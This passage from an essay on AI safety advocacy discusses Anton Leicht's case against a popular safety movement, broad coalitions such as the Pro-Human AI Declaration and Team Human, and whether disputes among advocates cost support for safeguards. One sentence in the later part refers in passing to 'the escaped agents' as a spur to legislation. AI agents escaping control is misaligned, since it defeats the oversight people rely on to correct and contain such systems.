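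The same concern with present harms can lead to opposition instead. Lofgren and Eshoo rejected SB 1047 partly because it prioritized catastrophe over scams and abuse. A bill that addressed both might have been harder for them to oppose, but they had several other objections, including its effect on open models and their view that Congress should regulate AI.

### Leicht's case against a movement

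Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that building a popular movement to win over such critics would backfire. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he points out that useful demands keep changing. A movement that had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on computing power, would now be stuck with an unworkable policy. Specialists can drop an outdated request quickly, but supporters who have marched for it may feel betrayed. Brexit campaigners had a single large goal that never changed, and he doesn't think AI safety has one.

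Progress in reducing the risk of extinction is also hard to see. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits if the number stops falling. Leicht expects a movement without such a measure to drift toward causes that attract more people, such as jobs, inequality or dislike of technology companies, until safety is a minor part of it.

Leicht also argues that visible involvement by safety donors can make a campaign less credible. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Leicht thinks the opposition to the ban, which Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn helped to lead, succeeded because senators believed it came from ordinary voters. If safety donors had visibly organised it, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as a paid campaign. He reports that senior officials already watch where safety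 groups get their money.

He accepts that vocal activists can help moderates when audiences can clearly tell them apart. He doubts that audiences could do so here, since the same donors would often fund both the protesters and the policy experts. In the earlier lumping example, he thinks this shared funding would keep L high whatever the experts said about the protesters. He prefers narrow groups that represent young people, artists or workers, and gives Encode, a youth organisation, as a good example. But Encode was one of SB 1047's three sponsors, alongside the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, so a narrow group can still be associated with the wider field.

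Others have built broad coalitions anyway. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of PauseAI, ControlAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Progressive Democrats of America and Merve Hickok's Center for AI & Digital Policy. It asks for independent oversight, a working off-switch, honest descriptions of what AI systems can do, and a ban on superintelligence, so a teachers' union and PauseAI could sign it for entirely different reasons. The same text appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*.

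In autumn 2026 the Center for AI Safety appealed directly to the public. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign led by YouTube creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. On its website, the campaign warns that AI could be the last thing that ever happens to humanity, then turns to scams, deepfakes and artists who have to compete with copies of themselves.

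That mixture looks a lot like the drift Leicht predicted. But the demand is still about the pace of AI, and the Pro-Human declaration puts its prohibition on superintelligence near the top, so the other causes haven't displaced safety so far. A demand for a global slowdown is also broad enough to stay relevant as the technology changes, which partly answers Leicht's point about outdated demands. But he also argues that a politician can respond to a vague demand with a popular but useless law. For example, someone who signs Team Human's statement hasn't told her representative whether to vote for MONITOR or for SAFE.

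Leicht's warning about credibility is harder to check. Three bills with real powers reached Congress within months of these campaigns, so organised support didn't make legislators ignore the issue. But legislators may have been responding to Mythos, the escaped agents and the polls, and might have introduced the same bills without Team Human.

### Different audiences, and what quarrels have cost

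Some activists think the camps can divide the work. Researchers like Shlegeris persuade company staff, ControlAI persuades members of parliament, and Team Human reaches people who would never read either. A PauseAI volunteer may find it hard to get a conversation with staff at a leading AI company, but Shlegeris can have that conversation. On this view, public disagreements do little damage because each audience mostly listens to its own messenger.

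Defeating the ban on state AI laws in the Senate in 2025 required Republican votes, and Bannon could reach Republicans in a way that Anthropic, which also opposed the ban, could not. Leicht adds that PauseAI contributed very little by comparison, so the vote is some evidence for the value of having different messengers, but not for the value of messengers with high catastrophe estimates.

The other is a September 2026 letter in which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked President Trump to publish the government's confidential framework for reviewing advanced AI models. The signatories ranged from the Alliance for Secure AI to the National Fair Housing Alliance and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. The letter doesn't mention extinction, and each group had its own reason to sign. They presented a united front, but officials still wouldn't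 disclose the framework, The Information reported in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Audiences overlap, however, so a remark meant for one can reach another. Legislators heard both Anthropic and the sponsors of SB 1047, and critics used the attack on Altman's home against people who had never met the suspect. If public quarrels do serious harm, there should be cases in which a shared safeguard lost votes, money or signatures because moderates and high-estimate advocates attacked each other.

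None of the episodes described here shows that the divide split support for a safeguard. SB 1047 comes closest, because Amodei criticised the bill's supporters in a letter to Newsom, who had to decide whether to sign it. But Amodei also told him that the bill was probably worth signing, and Newsom gave a different reason for the veto. The Great American AI Act lost supporters over preemption. Some people declined to sign the statements on superintelligence because they disagreed with them, feared their employer or objected to the wording, but they were still free to support audits. Leicht has urged donors to keep away from movement-building, but he names no group in his essay that lost a grant because of the divide.

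Damage of this kind could easily stay hidden. A senator's aide who drops an audit bill because safety advocates can't agree is unlikely to say so, and a donor can let a grant lapse without giving a reason. The best evidence would be a record from the time, such as a foundation's notes on why it rejected an application, or an aide's memo advising a senator to wait until the advocates agreed.
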